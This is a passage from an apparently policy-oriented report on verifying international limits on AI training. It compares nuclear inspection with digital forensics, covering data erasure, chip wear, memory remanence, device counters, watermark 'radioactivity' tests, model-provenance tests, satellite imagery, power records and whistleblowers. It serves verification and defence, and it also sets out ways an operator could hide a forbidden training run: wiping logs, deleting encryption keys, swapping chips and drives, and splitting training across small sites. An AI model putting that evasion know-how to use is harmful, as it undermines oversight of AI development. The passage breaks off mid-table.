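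The remaining files take up more space in total, but still very little of the building. Twenty trillion tokens at four bytes each take up 80 terabytes. If the operator kept 100 full checkpoints, those would take up 1.6 petabytes, or roughly 55 of the same drives. All of it would fit in a single storage cabinet, in a data center with thousands of racks of accelerators.

Finding every copy of the files may take longer than deleting them. Backup software copies them, engineers move them between systems, and monitoring programs may send logs to another company. In the July draft of a US government standard on erasing data, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) warn that an organization will probably lose control of some of its sensitive information if it has not identified where that information is.

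The operator still has an easier job than someone cleaning up uranium particles, because a computer can search its own storage for a file. But the search can miss a copy on a laptop or a forgotten backup.

### What erasure removes

The finished standard, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), came out in September 2025 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It defines sanitization more narrowly than this report does, as making access to the data on a storage device infeasible "for a given level of effort". The July draft describes three levels:

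- **Clear** replaces the data in every location that a user can reach, which protects against simple recovery methods. Flash drives also have spare areas that a user cannot reach, and old data may remain there.
- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory, and the device may still be usable afterwards.
- **Destroy** does the same but leaves a device that nobody can use for storage again.

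One way to purge an encrypted drive is to remove the key and leave the scrambled data in place. According to the draft, this typically takes a fraction of a second, but the data may still be recoverable if a copy of the key exists elsewhere or if someone stored the data before turning on encryption.

Crews at the nuclear sites had no equivalent of a purge, since they could never be sure that a foreign laboratory would find nothing. But a purge gives that assurance only for the data on one device. The same log may still exist on another machine, and the purge does not change what employees remember.

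### Clean-up time and inspection notice

Nuclear clean-ups took months or, at Parchin, years, and the IAEA's notice periods suit evidence that takes this long to remove. Under the agency's model additional protocol (reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), inspectors must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice and state their reasons. To see another place on a site they are already inspecting, they can give as little as two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Some routine inspections at declared facilities come with no notice, according to IAEA guidance.

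In practice a state often has more warning than this. When the agency has a question or finds an inconsistency, it must usually let the state respond before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. A state can also refuse access, as Iran did for months at Varamin. The protocol applies only to states that have accepted it. By the end of 2025 it was in force in 144 states, but not in Iran, which signed it in 2003.

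A crew cannot scrape and landscape a site in 24 hours, so most of the uranium evidence would survive even a full day's notice. By contrast, a day is more than enough time to erase digital evidence. Overwriting a 16-terabyte hard drive at a typical 250 megabytes a second takes about 18 hours, and deleting an encryption key is practically instant. Limiting notice to two hours would help only against the slowest methods. An unannounced visit is better, but inspectors still have to get from the gate to the machines, and guards can delay them, as they did at Fallujah.

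Short notice of an inspection would be useful for checking the hardware, since nobody can move thousands of tonnes of racks in a day. It could also help during a training run, because the operator would have to stop weeks of work to hide it. Once the run is over, the length of the notice hardly matters, because the operator can delete the logs and old checkpoints months before anyone asks to visit.

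The operator will want to keep the finished weights, since they were the purpose of the run. At least one copy must therefore still exist, but it may be on a drive in another country.

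## Physical traces that computing leaves in chips and storage

An operator can wipe every drive in a data center, but the accelerators that did the forbidden training normally stay in their racks. Chips wear as they work, and some kinds of memory keep data longer than their users expect. If these traces showed what the chips had computed, deleting the files would not be enough to hide a training run.

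### How chips wear

A transistor is a tiny switch that turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. A very thin layer of insulation next to the gate slowly traps electric charge while the gate is under voltage, which raises the threshold and makes the transistor switch more slowly. Engineers call this bias temperature instability. According to *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), it progresses faster at higher voltages and temperatures, and in transistors whose gates spend more time under voltage.

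Switching also causes wear. *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (2026) explains that strong electric fields speed up charge carriers until some of them enter the insulation. The wires between transistors age through electromigration, in which the current gradually pushes metal atoms along the wire. This raises the wire's resistance and may eventually break it. Designers can build a test wire into a chip and track its resistance, but attempts to read a chip's past have mostly relied on bias temperature instability.

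Heat has a large effect on all of these processes. *GreenDynaMix* (2026), a paper about chips that run language models, uses the industry's standard formula to compare wear at two temperatures:

rate at T₂ ÷ rate at T₁ = e^[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

The temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is an activation energy, which the paper assumes is 0.7 electronvolts. By this formula, a chip at 70°C wears about twice as fast as one at 60°C, and a chip at 80°C wears about four times as fast as one at 60°C.

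Transistors slow down as they wear, which would eventually cause errors, so designers set the clock somewhat below a new chip's maximum speed. A worn accelerator can therefore run at the same clock speed as a new one, and telling them apart takes a special measurement.

### Telling a used chip from a new one

One such measurement uses a ring oscillator, a loop with an odd number of inverters. Each inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and because their number is odd, the loop keeps flipping between the two. *A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring on Embedded Systems* (2023) gives the oscillator's frequency as 1/(2nt), where n is the number of inverters and t is the delay in each. If wear adds 1 percent to the delay, the frequency drops by about 1 percent.

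An inspector would also need to know the frequency when the chip was new. One design tries to avoid this by putting two oscillators on the chip, one that always runs and one that rarely does, and comparing them. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) rates this design's accuracy as low, because small manufacturing differences between the two oscillators can look like wear.

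Another method needs no special sensor because it uses SRAM, a fast memory found in most processors. Each SRAM cell contains two inverters that keep each other in a stable state. When the power comes on, the side with the lower threshold voltage usually switches on first, which sets the cell to 0 or 1. If a cell has held a 1 for a long time, the wear makes it more likely to start as a 0.

Researchers developed this method mainly to catch dealers who sell used chips as new. In *Silicon Dating*, Williams, Lind and colleagues (2020) used heat and high voltage to add the equivalent of five years of aging to microcontrollers, the small chips that run appliances. They then used their measurements to simulate 1,000 new and 1,000 used chips. Their test classified 84 percent of the simulated chips correctly without information about which program the chips had run, and 92 percent with it.

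The test works because most programs store more zeros than ones, so the cells wear unevenly. When the memory held English text, which has a more even mix of zeros and ones, accuracy fell to between 64 and 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An accelerator's SRAM holds constantly changing numbers, so its wear may be even more balanced.

An inspector would rather know how many hours a chip had worked. In *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning*, Lanzieri, Kietzmann and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate this for 154 small computer boards that researchers across France had used for 2 to 18 months. They recorded the starting state of each board's memory 1,000 times and trained software on 107 of the boards to predict the hours of use. On the other 47, the best version was wrong by about 24 percent on average. Some of this error may come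 from the data, since the team knew how long users had booked each board but not how hard it had worked.

### How much of the wear disappears at rest

Part of the wear disappears when the voltage is off. Williams and colleagues left their aged chips without power for six weeks, and the accuracy of their test dropped by about 7 percent. They write that recovery is fastest at the start and that most of the damage is permanent. However, *NBTI in Nanoscale MOSFETs* (2014) found that both the recovery and the permanent wear differed strongly from one transistor to the next.

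A counterfeiter can also try to reverse the effect by making the memory hold the opposite values. Williams and colleagues calculated that undoing five years of wear would take seven days per chip if the counterfeiter could raise the memory's voltage. On a chip with a built-in voltage regulator, it would take about 2.8 years at 85°C.

### Recovering old data from worn circuits

A circuit wears differently depending on which values it held, so the wear can preserve some of the data. The best demonstration used FPGAs, chips whose wiring the user can reprogram. Cloud companies rent these out and wipe them between customers.

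In *Pentimento*, Drewes, Althoff and colleagues (2023) kept a new FPGA in an oven at 60°C for 200 hours while 64 of its signal routes each held a randomly chosen 0 or 1. Every hour they briefly loaded a timing circuit to compare how fast rising and falling signals crossed each route. After 200 hours, the difference had shifted by one or two picoseconds (trillionths of a second) on the shortest routes, which a signal crosses in about 1,000 picoseconds, and by 10 or 11 picoseconds on routes ten times as long. The direction of the shift showed whether the route had held a 0 or a 1.

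The team then applied the opposite values. Routes that had held a 1 returned to their original timing within 30 to 50 hours, while those that had held a 0 took more than 200 hours. Recovery was faster than in *Silicon Dating*, but the FPGA had aged for only 200 hours, and the opposite values also wore the other transistors, which helped cancel the difference.

The effect was much weaker on rented Amazon FPGAs that may have been four years old, at no more than 0.2 picoseconds on the shortest routes. Drewes and colleagues still used it to imitate an attack on a previous customer. They held secret values on the routes for 200 hours without measuring anything, then set every route to 0 and watched for 25 hours. The routes that had held a 1 could be identified because they drifted back toward their old timing. In an earlier laboratory experiment that they describe, researchers recovered data from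 an FPGA that had been without power for several weeks, but this required 922 hours of wear at high temperature and a very precise external clock.

An AI accelerator offers hardly any of these conditions:

- **Fixed values.** The FPGA routes held the same bit for days. During training, the weights change after every batch, and the arithmetic circuits handle new numbers many millions of times a second. The weights do stay fixed during inference, but they sit mainly in a different kind of memory, which stores bits as charge.
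- **A known layout.** Drewes and colleagues knew which route carried which bit. For an accelerator, inspectors would need that information from the manufacturer.
- **A sensor.** They could program a timing circuit into the FPGA. The factory fixes an accelerator's circuits, so inspectors can use only the sensors it already has.

The amounts of data are also very different. The experiment recovered 64 bits, whereas the weights of a trillion-weight model take up 16 trillion.

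SRAM can carry a similar imprint. Hovanes, Zhong and Guin (2022), in *Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs*, stored an image in memory chips, aged them for as little as four hours at 85°C, and partly recovered the image from the values the cells took at power-up. They needed a record of each chip's power-up values from when it was new. Even with that record, about half of the cells provide no information, because the wear only strengthens the bias they already had. Combining data from several chips that held the same content recovers some of what is missing. The method would suit firmware that stays in one place for years, but not the temporary numbers in a training run.

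### Data left in memory

An accelerator's main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip must refresh it every 32 or 64 milliseconds. After the power goes off, the bits last for seconds at most, according to *Dataplant* (2019), but cold slows the leak. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) describes an experiment in which Halderman and colleagues cooled a chip to −50°C with a can of compressed air, and 99.9 percent of the data survived for minutes.

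*Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms* (2024) measured how data in the memory of four accelerator cards decayed after a reset stopped the memory from being refreshed. Some bits survived for more than 18 minutes. At that point, a little over half of the four-bit pieces were still correct, but only 1.5 percent of the 32-bit values were intact.

A running machine's DRAM may contain the weights of the model it is training, which would be excellent evidence, but inspectors would have to reach the machine before anyone switched it off. Newer laboratory methods do not remove this limit. *Chypothermia* (2026) describes an attack that needs no control over the chip's software, but the memory must still hold the data, in extreme cold.

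Solid-state drives use flash memory, which keeps its charge without power and cannot overwrite data in place. When a user changes a file, the drive writes the new version elsewhere and erases the old block later. *Schemes for Privacy Data Destruction in a NAND Flash Memory* (2020) therefore describes the original data as quite likely to remain after a user deletes a file. Inspectors who seize a drive after a hasty deletion may find pieces of checkpoints or logs.

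A proper purge removes those pieces too. Each erasure also slightly damages the cell's insulation, so a worn cell can indicate how heavily someone used the drive, but this wear is much less informative than the erased files. An attempted purge may still leave data on the drive if the erase command does not work properly.

### What devices count

Many devices also keep permanent counts of their own use. In the manual for its monitoring software, Nvidia describes a small permanent store on each GPU for settings and status data. It includes:

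- **Memory errors.** The GPU keeps a lifetime total. An administrator could reset this total on older models, but not on the Ampere generation or later ones.
- **Repairs.** When a row of memory becomes unreliable, the GPU switches to a spare row. Nvidia's *User Visible Statistics* explains that the GPU records each of these repairs in the permanent store.
- **Running time.** A "black box" adds up time over the life of the driver, the software that operates the GPU. A driver can be running while the chip does nothing.

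The same manual lists a feature that smooths sudden changes in a large data center's power use. Its circuit wears out with use, and the GPU reports the percentage of the circuit's life that remains. Large training runs cause these changes because thousands of chips start and stop together, so heavy wear might hint at training. But an operator can leave the feature off or use it for other work.

A log of individual programs would be far more useful to an inspector. Nvidia's software can record each program and how long it ran, but an administrator has to turn on the logging and can clear the log. When the log is full, new entries replace the oldest.

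Drives typically count the hours they have been on, and most solid-state drives also count the data written to them. Deleting the files does not reset this count. An operator that saved a 14-terabyte checkpoint every hour for 50 days would write about 17 petabytes, even if it kept only the last few checkpoints. But that is only about 34 terabytes per drive across 500 drives, and copying a large dataset could produce the same count.

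Counters can also be wrong. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) found significant inconsistencies in the storage company Backblaze's records of running hours for about 4 percent of some 500,000 hard drives. In the largest group of these drives, the counter dropped by about 78,200 hours late in the drive's life, apparently because it had reached its limit and started again. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* describes a GPU with a reported lifetime total of more than 18 quintillion memory errors, caused by a miscalculation that a driver update fixed.

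Wear is unavoidable, but these counts exist only because a manufacturer chose to keep them. The change in the reset rule for memory errors shows how much the counts depend on the manufacturer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes going further, with chips that issue certificates of how long they have been active.

### How the traces score

| Trace | Left involuntarily? | Survives cleaning? | Identifies the activity? | Tied to a place and time? | Readable without the host's help? |
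|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor wear | Yes | Mostly, but later work adds to it | No, it reflects only total stress | No, the chip may have worked elsewhere | Only with the chip and a reliable reference |
| Old values imprinted in circuits | Only if they stay fixed for long enough | Partly; opposite values can cancel them | Possibly | Weakly | Only with a suitable sensor and the layout |
| Data in DRAM | Yes, while the machine runs | No | Yes, if it includes the weights and training state | Yes | No, the host can cut the power |
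| Deleted data in flash | Yes, after an ordinary deletion | Not a proper purge | Often | Only if dates survive | Only with the drive and any encryption key |
| Device counters | No, the manufacturer decides | Some do | No | To a device, but rarely to a date | Partly, since many readings pass through the host's software |

Transistor wear comes closest to the uranium particle on the first two tests, but it fails the third. This is a serious weakness, because wear shows only that a chip has been under stress, whereas a uranium particle's isotopes can show enrichment.

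### Could wear reveal a 50-day training run?

Suppose inspectors visit a declared data center whose chips have been in service for 18 months. They suspect that 27,500 of the chips, about 5 percent of a site the size of Colossus 2, spent 50 days training a forbidden model. The operator says these chips only ever ran a chatbot.

Suppose the method for the French boards works equally well on accelerators, which is a generous assumption. For a chip that has been under load for 12 months, an error of 24 percent is almost three months in either direction, so a 50-day run would be too short to detect on a single chip. If the errors are independent, averaging over 27,500 chips would reduce the uncertainty to about half a day.

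The most important errors would be correlated across chips. If the inspectors assume that the chips ran at 60°C when they really ran at 70°C, they will overestimate every chip's operating hours by a factor of two. To correct for this, they would need similar chips with a known history, or temperature logs that the operator could not have altered.

The timing of the run matters too. In *Silicon Dating*, more than 60 percent of the five-year change happened in the first 4.6 months. If accelerators age the same way, a 50-day run in a chip's fourth year would add only about 1 percent to the total change.

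A chip's clock speed would not reliably show how worn it is. *PRISM* (2025) reports that the average clock speeds of 286,212 fully busy GPUs ranged from about 945 to 1,980 megahertz. Wear can slow a chip, but *Guard* (2026) also lists overheating and unstable power as possible causes.

Even if the inspectors knew exactly how many hours a chip had been under load, they could not tell what the load had been. *GreenDynaMix* measured GPU utilization of about 100 percent while a small language model did only inference. That figure means only that the GPU was always running something, and training might still work it harder and make it hotter. But by the wear formula, the inspectors would see the same wear after 50 days of training at 80°C as after about 98 days of inference at 70°C.

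No published study appears to have tested whether anyone can infer an AI accelerator's past work from its wear. Work from 2025 and 2026 has other aims. *Aging-aware CPU Core Management for Embodied Carbon Amortization in Cloud LLM Inference* (2025), for example, models how inference wears out server processors so that they can be used longer. Training might wear parts of a chip differently than inference does, and nobody can rule that out without a test. A direct test would run identical accelerators for months on known mixtures of training and inference, then ask a laboratory that did not know the mixtures to identify them.

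Wear would be more useful for disproving a claim that chips had never run. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) describes a test that could recognize small used chips after nine days of ageing, with error rates below 1 in 10,000. If a similar test works on accelerators, an operator could not easily pass off thousands of heavily used chips as unopened spares.

### Using or replacing the hardware

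The cheapest way to hide the wear from a training run is to keep using the chips. A year of ordinary inference adds more wear and earns the operator money. At a nuclear site, by contrast, more declared work would not remove the particles left by earlier secret work.

An operator could also replace the chips. The 27,500 chips fill about 380 racks, which weigh over 500 tonnes and would take about 27 trucks to move. Buying new chips would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the operator might instead swap the old ones for chips from another of its data centers. Inspectors would need a list of serial numbers from before the swap to detect it. Each Nvidia board has a unique serial number, which is printed on the board and readable by software.

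Drives are much easier to replace, and data centers replace them routinely. In the Backblaze records, about 31,000 of some 490,000 drives had failed by the end of 2025. An operator can shred the drives from a forbidden run and say they failed. New replacements may attract attention if their counters show only a few hours of use, but the operator can install second-hand drives instead. Drives with earlier use are common even in ordinary data centers. Almost 16 percent of the drives in the Backblaze records were already more than 30 days old when they first appeared.

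## Traces of data and ancestry in the trained model

An operator who shreds the drives and swaps the chips after a forbidden training run will usually keep the finished model. That model may carry evidence of the data it was trained on, or of an older model the operator started from. Deleting the training files does not remove this evidence, which is the closest match in computing to uranium's isotopic signature.

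### Comparing a model with chance

The evidence is statistical, so nobody can find it by reading a few of the model's answers. Suppose a company uses a secret key to mark the text its model writes. After every two words, the key designates a different quarter of the vocabulary as "green", and the company's model slightly favors green words. An inspector who has the key then asks a suspect model to predict 1,000 words. A model that never trained on marked text should choose a green word about 250 times, and chance would rarely move the count by more than 30. If the count is 300, the probability of getting a count at least that high by chance, called the p-value, is about 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

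With more predictions, the inspector can detect a much weaker preference. Suppose the suspect model chooses green words 26 percent of the time instead of 25. That is 10 extra green words in 1,000 predictions, which could easily happen by chance. Over 225,000 predictions it is 2,250 extra, and chance would almost never add even 1,000.

A low p-value makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the test may still be faulty. The p-value is also not the probability that the operator is innocent.

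### Marked images and watermarked text

In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea of marking data so that it leaves a trace in any model trained on it. They named the method after the radioactive tracers that doctors use, and called their marked images "isotopes".

An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers and compares the list with a set of weights for each class, such as "cat". The researchers chose a secret random direction for each class and marked its pictures by changing the pixels, too slightly for anyone to notice, so that the numbers shifted in that direction. A network trained on the marked pictures learned weights that were shifted in the same direction. An inspector can check a network for this shift by measuring the angle between each class's weights and its secret direction. The two are usually close to perpendicular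 in a network that wasn't trained on marked pictures.

The team tested this on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs. Marking 1 percent of them gave a p-value of about 1 in 10,000 and barely affected the network's accuracy. With the same share marked, the p-value ranged from 1 in 140 to 1 in 8 million, depending on the network's design. Without access to the weights, the researchers had to mark about 20 percent of the photographs. They also assumed that whoever trained the network was not looking for marks.

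Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found the same effect with text in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. They used a green-word watermark like the one in the example, which developers had designed to recognize AI-written text. They had one language model write 100,000 watermarked instructions and answers, then fine-tuned a second model (trained it further on a small dataset) with varying shares of watermarked text. The table gives the share they needed and the p-value they reached.

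| What the inspector can see | Inspector does not have the training text | Inspector has all the marked text |
|---|---|---|
| The model's probabilities for each next word | 5 percent marked, p below 10⁻⁵ | 1 percent marked, p below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Only the model's replies | About 10 percent marked, p below 10⁻⁵ | 1 percent marked, p below 10⁻¹⁰ |

Testing a model from its replies alone took roughly 10,000 questions, and such a test can give false positives. A model may repeat green words because they were in the question. When the researchers did not exclude these repeats, models that had never seen marked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns that a model can also score above chance because it writes like the marked model, even if it never trained on marked text. Inspectors would therefore have to try any such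 test on models known not to have trained on marked text before accusing anyone.

Further training weakened the mark but did not remove it. When Sander's team fine-tuned a marked model again on human-written text, the average p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

### Newer tests for marked data

Recent work focuses on distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a detector flagged about 80 percent of the texts written by students of a watermarked teacher, compared with 1.3 to 1.4 percent for students of an unwatermarked one.

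The older test for replies does poorly when the watermark depends on several preceding words, because exact word sequences seldom recur. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by calculating how a small reference model would have to change to write like the suspect, and removing the part of that change that ordinary models share. They compare the remainder with the changes that watermarked text would cause, using the real key and many decoy keys. If the real key matches best out of 1,000 keys, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

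The test was run on 1,200 student models, with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. It identified 79 percent of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45 percent when it depended on three. The 2024 test identified 29 percent and 1.3 percent, respectively. Later reinforcement learning did not hide the watermark. Continued training on unmarked text made it harder to detect from the models' replies, but it remained easy to find in the weights.

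A mark can even pass to a model that is never given marked text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the student model wrote all the answers itself, and another model only scored them, raising or lowering scores slightly for habits such as a preferred way of solving a problem. The student learned these habits. The test identified all 8 marked models and flagged none of the 40 unmarked ones.

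These marks are now used outside the laboratory. Claude models released since August 2026 watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares the method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice, where the moves look random to anyone who doesn't know which digits to check. About 190 organizations have signed the EU code on marking AI-generated content. As watermarked text spreads across the web, developers will collect some of it by accident, so a faint watermark in a model may prove as little as the two uranium particles at Parchin.

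A watermark also cannot help with text that the operator collected before the marking began, as *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) points out. Some tests therefore look for patterns that occur naturally in the teacher's output. For all 19 students in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), the test picked the true teacher from four candidates far more often than the 25 percent expected by chance. But the test needs candidates to compare, and an operator may have used a teacher that nobody thought to include.

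### Testing whether one model descends from another

An operator can save most of the cost of training by starting from weights someone else has released. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether a model was built this way, which compares its weights with those of the suspected source.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units. Each unit's job depends on the model's random starting weights, so unit 17 in one model would resemble unit 17 in an unrelated model only by chance. Fine-tuning usually leaves the units in place. A test for shared ancestry therefore pairs each unit with the most similar unit in the other model and checks whether their positions agree. With only ten units, random pairing would match all ten positions about once in 3.6 million tries.

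The researchers compared 21 models that shared one design, which made 210 pairs. The test found all 69 related pairs, including one in which a model had trained on 750 billion more tokens than its parent. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Meta's Llama 2.

But the test detects shared starting weights, not shared training data. When the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random weights, the test correctly classified them as unrelated. It would also classify a distilled student as unrelated to its teacher if the student started from its own random weights. A forbidden model trained from scratch has no ancestor for inspectors to find.

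Other weight comparisons have similar strengths and gaps. The fingerprint in *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) uses a model's random starting weights and identified the model's descendants even after further training on very different text. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports that long further training weakened its signal but left it detectable. Its test cannot show which of two related models came first, so inspectors would need dates from another source.

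Inspectors who can only ask the model questions can check how often its next word matches the suspected parent's. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, did this with 3,000 prompts on more than 600 models, and measured how often unrelated models agree, for comparison. Between 90 and 95 percent of the models they flagged were derived from the parent they named, and they found 80 to 90 percent of all derived models. When they used only four randomly chosen comparison models, more than 90 percent of the identifications in their more varied set of models were wrong. The largest model they tested had 4 billion weights, so these error rates may not hold for today's largest models.

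*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one language model was derived from another. The test relies on models memorizing text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle their data, so how well an unrelated model predicts the text should not depend on that order. Among more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. In one model, the order of the early data was still detectable after training on 2.3 trillion more tokens, although the test then needed 256 million tokens of queries.

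This method also revealed an error in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model. According to the documentation, the model was trained on data without duplicate documents, but the test strongly suggested that its developers had used the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). An inspector could check an operator's declaration in the same way, but would need the order of the training data, which the operator may have deleted.

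### How the marks compare with isotopes

A laboratory that finds uranium containing 90 percent uranium-235 knows that somebody enriched it, because natural uranium has almost the same isotopic mix everywhere. Models have no comparable natural baseline, so every test above compares the suspect model with something that somebody else has kept, such as a secret key, a parent model's weights or an ordered list of training data. Inspectors would have their own reference if they had taken a snapshot of the weights earlier.

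Uranium enrichment is also the activity that nuclear inspectors are looking for, whereas it may be legal for a model to descend from a public one or to pick up a habit from watermarked text. The marks in a model are most useful against a specific false claim. For example, if an operator says that a powerful model is only a lightly fine-tuned copy of a public one, but a reliable weight test finds no relation between them, the operator has to explain where the model was trained.

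The marks do best on the first two of the five tests. The operator leaves them involuntarily, although a watermark is present only if someone else marked the data first. They survive the deletion of every file except the model, and often survive much further training. However, changes to a model can weaken fingerprints based on its weights, as Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*.

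The marks identify data or descent, which is only part of what the third test requires. They do not show how much computing the operator used, so an inspector cannot use them to tell whether a run broke a cap on training. The strength of a mark does not show this either, because in the experiments by Sander's team it grew with the share of marked text, the number of passes over the data and the size of each adjustment to the weights. An inspector cannot use the p-value to separate these factors.

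These traces do worst on the fourth test, because every copy of a model carries the same marks and nothing in the weights identifies the building where the chips were. A mark can sometimes show the earliest date that training could have ended. If a model carries a watermark whose key first came into use in August 2026, the operator cannot truthfully say that its training ended in 2025.

If the operator sells access to the model as a chatbot, inspectors can question it from abroad and check it for these traces without the host's help, but they cannot run tests that need the weights. If the operator keeps the model on a hidden drive or destroys it, inspectors have nothing to test.

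## Evidence the operator cannot erase: outside records and sealed logs

If an operator destroys both the model and the files, inspectors have almost nothing to examine at the site. But satellite companies still have their photographs, the power company has its meter readings, and the engineers remember what they worked on. Governments could also agree in advance on logs that the operator cannot change later, similar to the seals the IAEA puts on uranium containers.

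Outside records exist whether or not the host has signed an agreement, but most show only that a data center exists. Sealed logs can show what the chips did if somebody set up the logging before the run.

### Records that other people hold

The storage times in this table describe common practice and vary by country and company.

| Record | Who holds it | How long it lasts | What it shows | Use, or only existence? |
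|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Imaging companies, governments | Years | Buildings, cooling units, generators, substations | Mostly existence |
| Infrared images | Imaging companies, governments | Years, but only for the moments when a satellite passed over | Which equipment was giving off heat | Use, but not what kind |
| Electricity records | Power companies, grid operators | Usually years | Energy consumed | Amount of use, but not what kind |
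| Chip and equipment sales | Manufacturers, customs offices, banks | Usually years | How many chips a buyer received | Existence |
| Network traffic | Internet providers | Often only weeks or months | Volume and destination, rarely content | Hints of use |
| Staff testimony | Employees and contractors | As long as they remember and are willing to talk | Possibly the purpose, size and dates of a run | Use |

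### Measuring a data center from orbit

Nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data center gives a rough idea of how much computing equipment is inside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts count the cooling units in a satellite image, estimate each unit's capacity from its type and fans, and subtract an allowance for heat from other equipment. At a Google data center in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

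Most estimates are less precise. Where Epoch AI could compare its model's estimate with another figure, such as one based on the number of chips, the estimate was 77 to 118 percent of that figure. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, and manufacturers' specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts. An error of a factor of 1.4 would put the true figure as low as about 120 megawatts or as high as about 240.

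That is good enough to tell a very large data center from a medium-sized one, if analysts know where to look. As of December 2026, Epoch AI estimates its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI says many sites below 100 megawatts may be missing. The nine-megawatt site that could complete a forbidden run in nine months would be far below that size.

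Satellite photographs are also better at showing construction than use, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In April 2025 the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. A photograph taken 18 days earlier showed that builders had not finished the foundations. Photographs from this stage can sometimes show where the racks will go, but a satellite cannot see the chips once the roof is on.

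Images can show some signs that a data center is in use. Analysts at Epoch AI judged that one of the Huawei buildings was operating, in part because moving fans had left colored streaks in the image. Infrared cameras can also detect heat. In December 2025, the British company SatVu (2025) released an infrared image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, detailed enough to show heat from the cooling systems and substations. Heat shows that machines are running, but they may not be running AI. The Rockdale site, for example, belonged to a bitcoin mining company.

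### Power bills, chip orders and network traffic

Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating the number of arithmetic operations a site has performed from its energy use, but they warn that this may detect only large violations. For example, at 1.7 kilowatts per chip, the 50-day run on 5 percent of Colossus 2 would use about 56 gigawatt-hours. That is about 1 percent of the electricity the site's computers use in a year if the site runs at 70 percent of its capacity. The electricity bill might not change at all if the same chips would otherwise have been running a chatbot.

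Sales records can reveal a surge of chips into a country that has not declared a matching data center. A buyer can avoid detection by using shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips. Even an accurate sales record does not show how the chips will be used. Citing people familiar with the project, TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei accelerators in Inner Mongolia for inference and has no current plans to train on them. DeepSeek could change its plans after delivery.

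Internet providers can measure how much data a site exchanges and with whom, but encryption normally hides the content. Heavy traffic between two data centers might suggest that they are training a model together, but it could equally be a backup.

### What employees know

A former engineer may be able to tell inspectors the purpose of a run as well as its size, which is why the Iraqi who fled in 1991 was so useful. Wasil and colleagues propose secure reporting channels, legal protection and money for people who report violations. Their precedent is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information leads to. In one case, three people shared $83 million for exposing misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch.

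A government hiding its own training run could do more to silence people than an American bank can. It could keep the team small and stop its members from contacting foreigners. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, so that employees do not have to come forward on their own. Baker and colleagues cannot say how well whistleblower programs would work, because this depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are. Inspectors would also need some way to check a whistleblower's account, and by then the operator may have deleted the logs that could confirm it.

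### Spreading a run over many small sites

Images and power readings are most useful when training takes place in one big building. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer who instead trains across many small sites with ordinary internet connections. Each site has at most the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the limit above which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require registration.

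Each site trains its own copy of the model for several batches, rather than exchanging corrections after every one, then sends a compressed summary of what changed, and all the sites average their results. This uses less than 40 megabits a second per site, which is below the 57 that the average American household connection can upload. An operator can vary the timing of the traffic to disguise it. Two eight-chip servers draw only about 20 kilowatts.

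| Computation | Sites needed | Cost of hardware | Equivalent computation in one efficient run |
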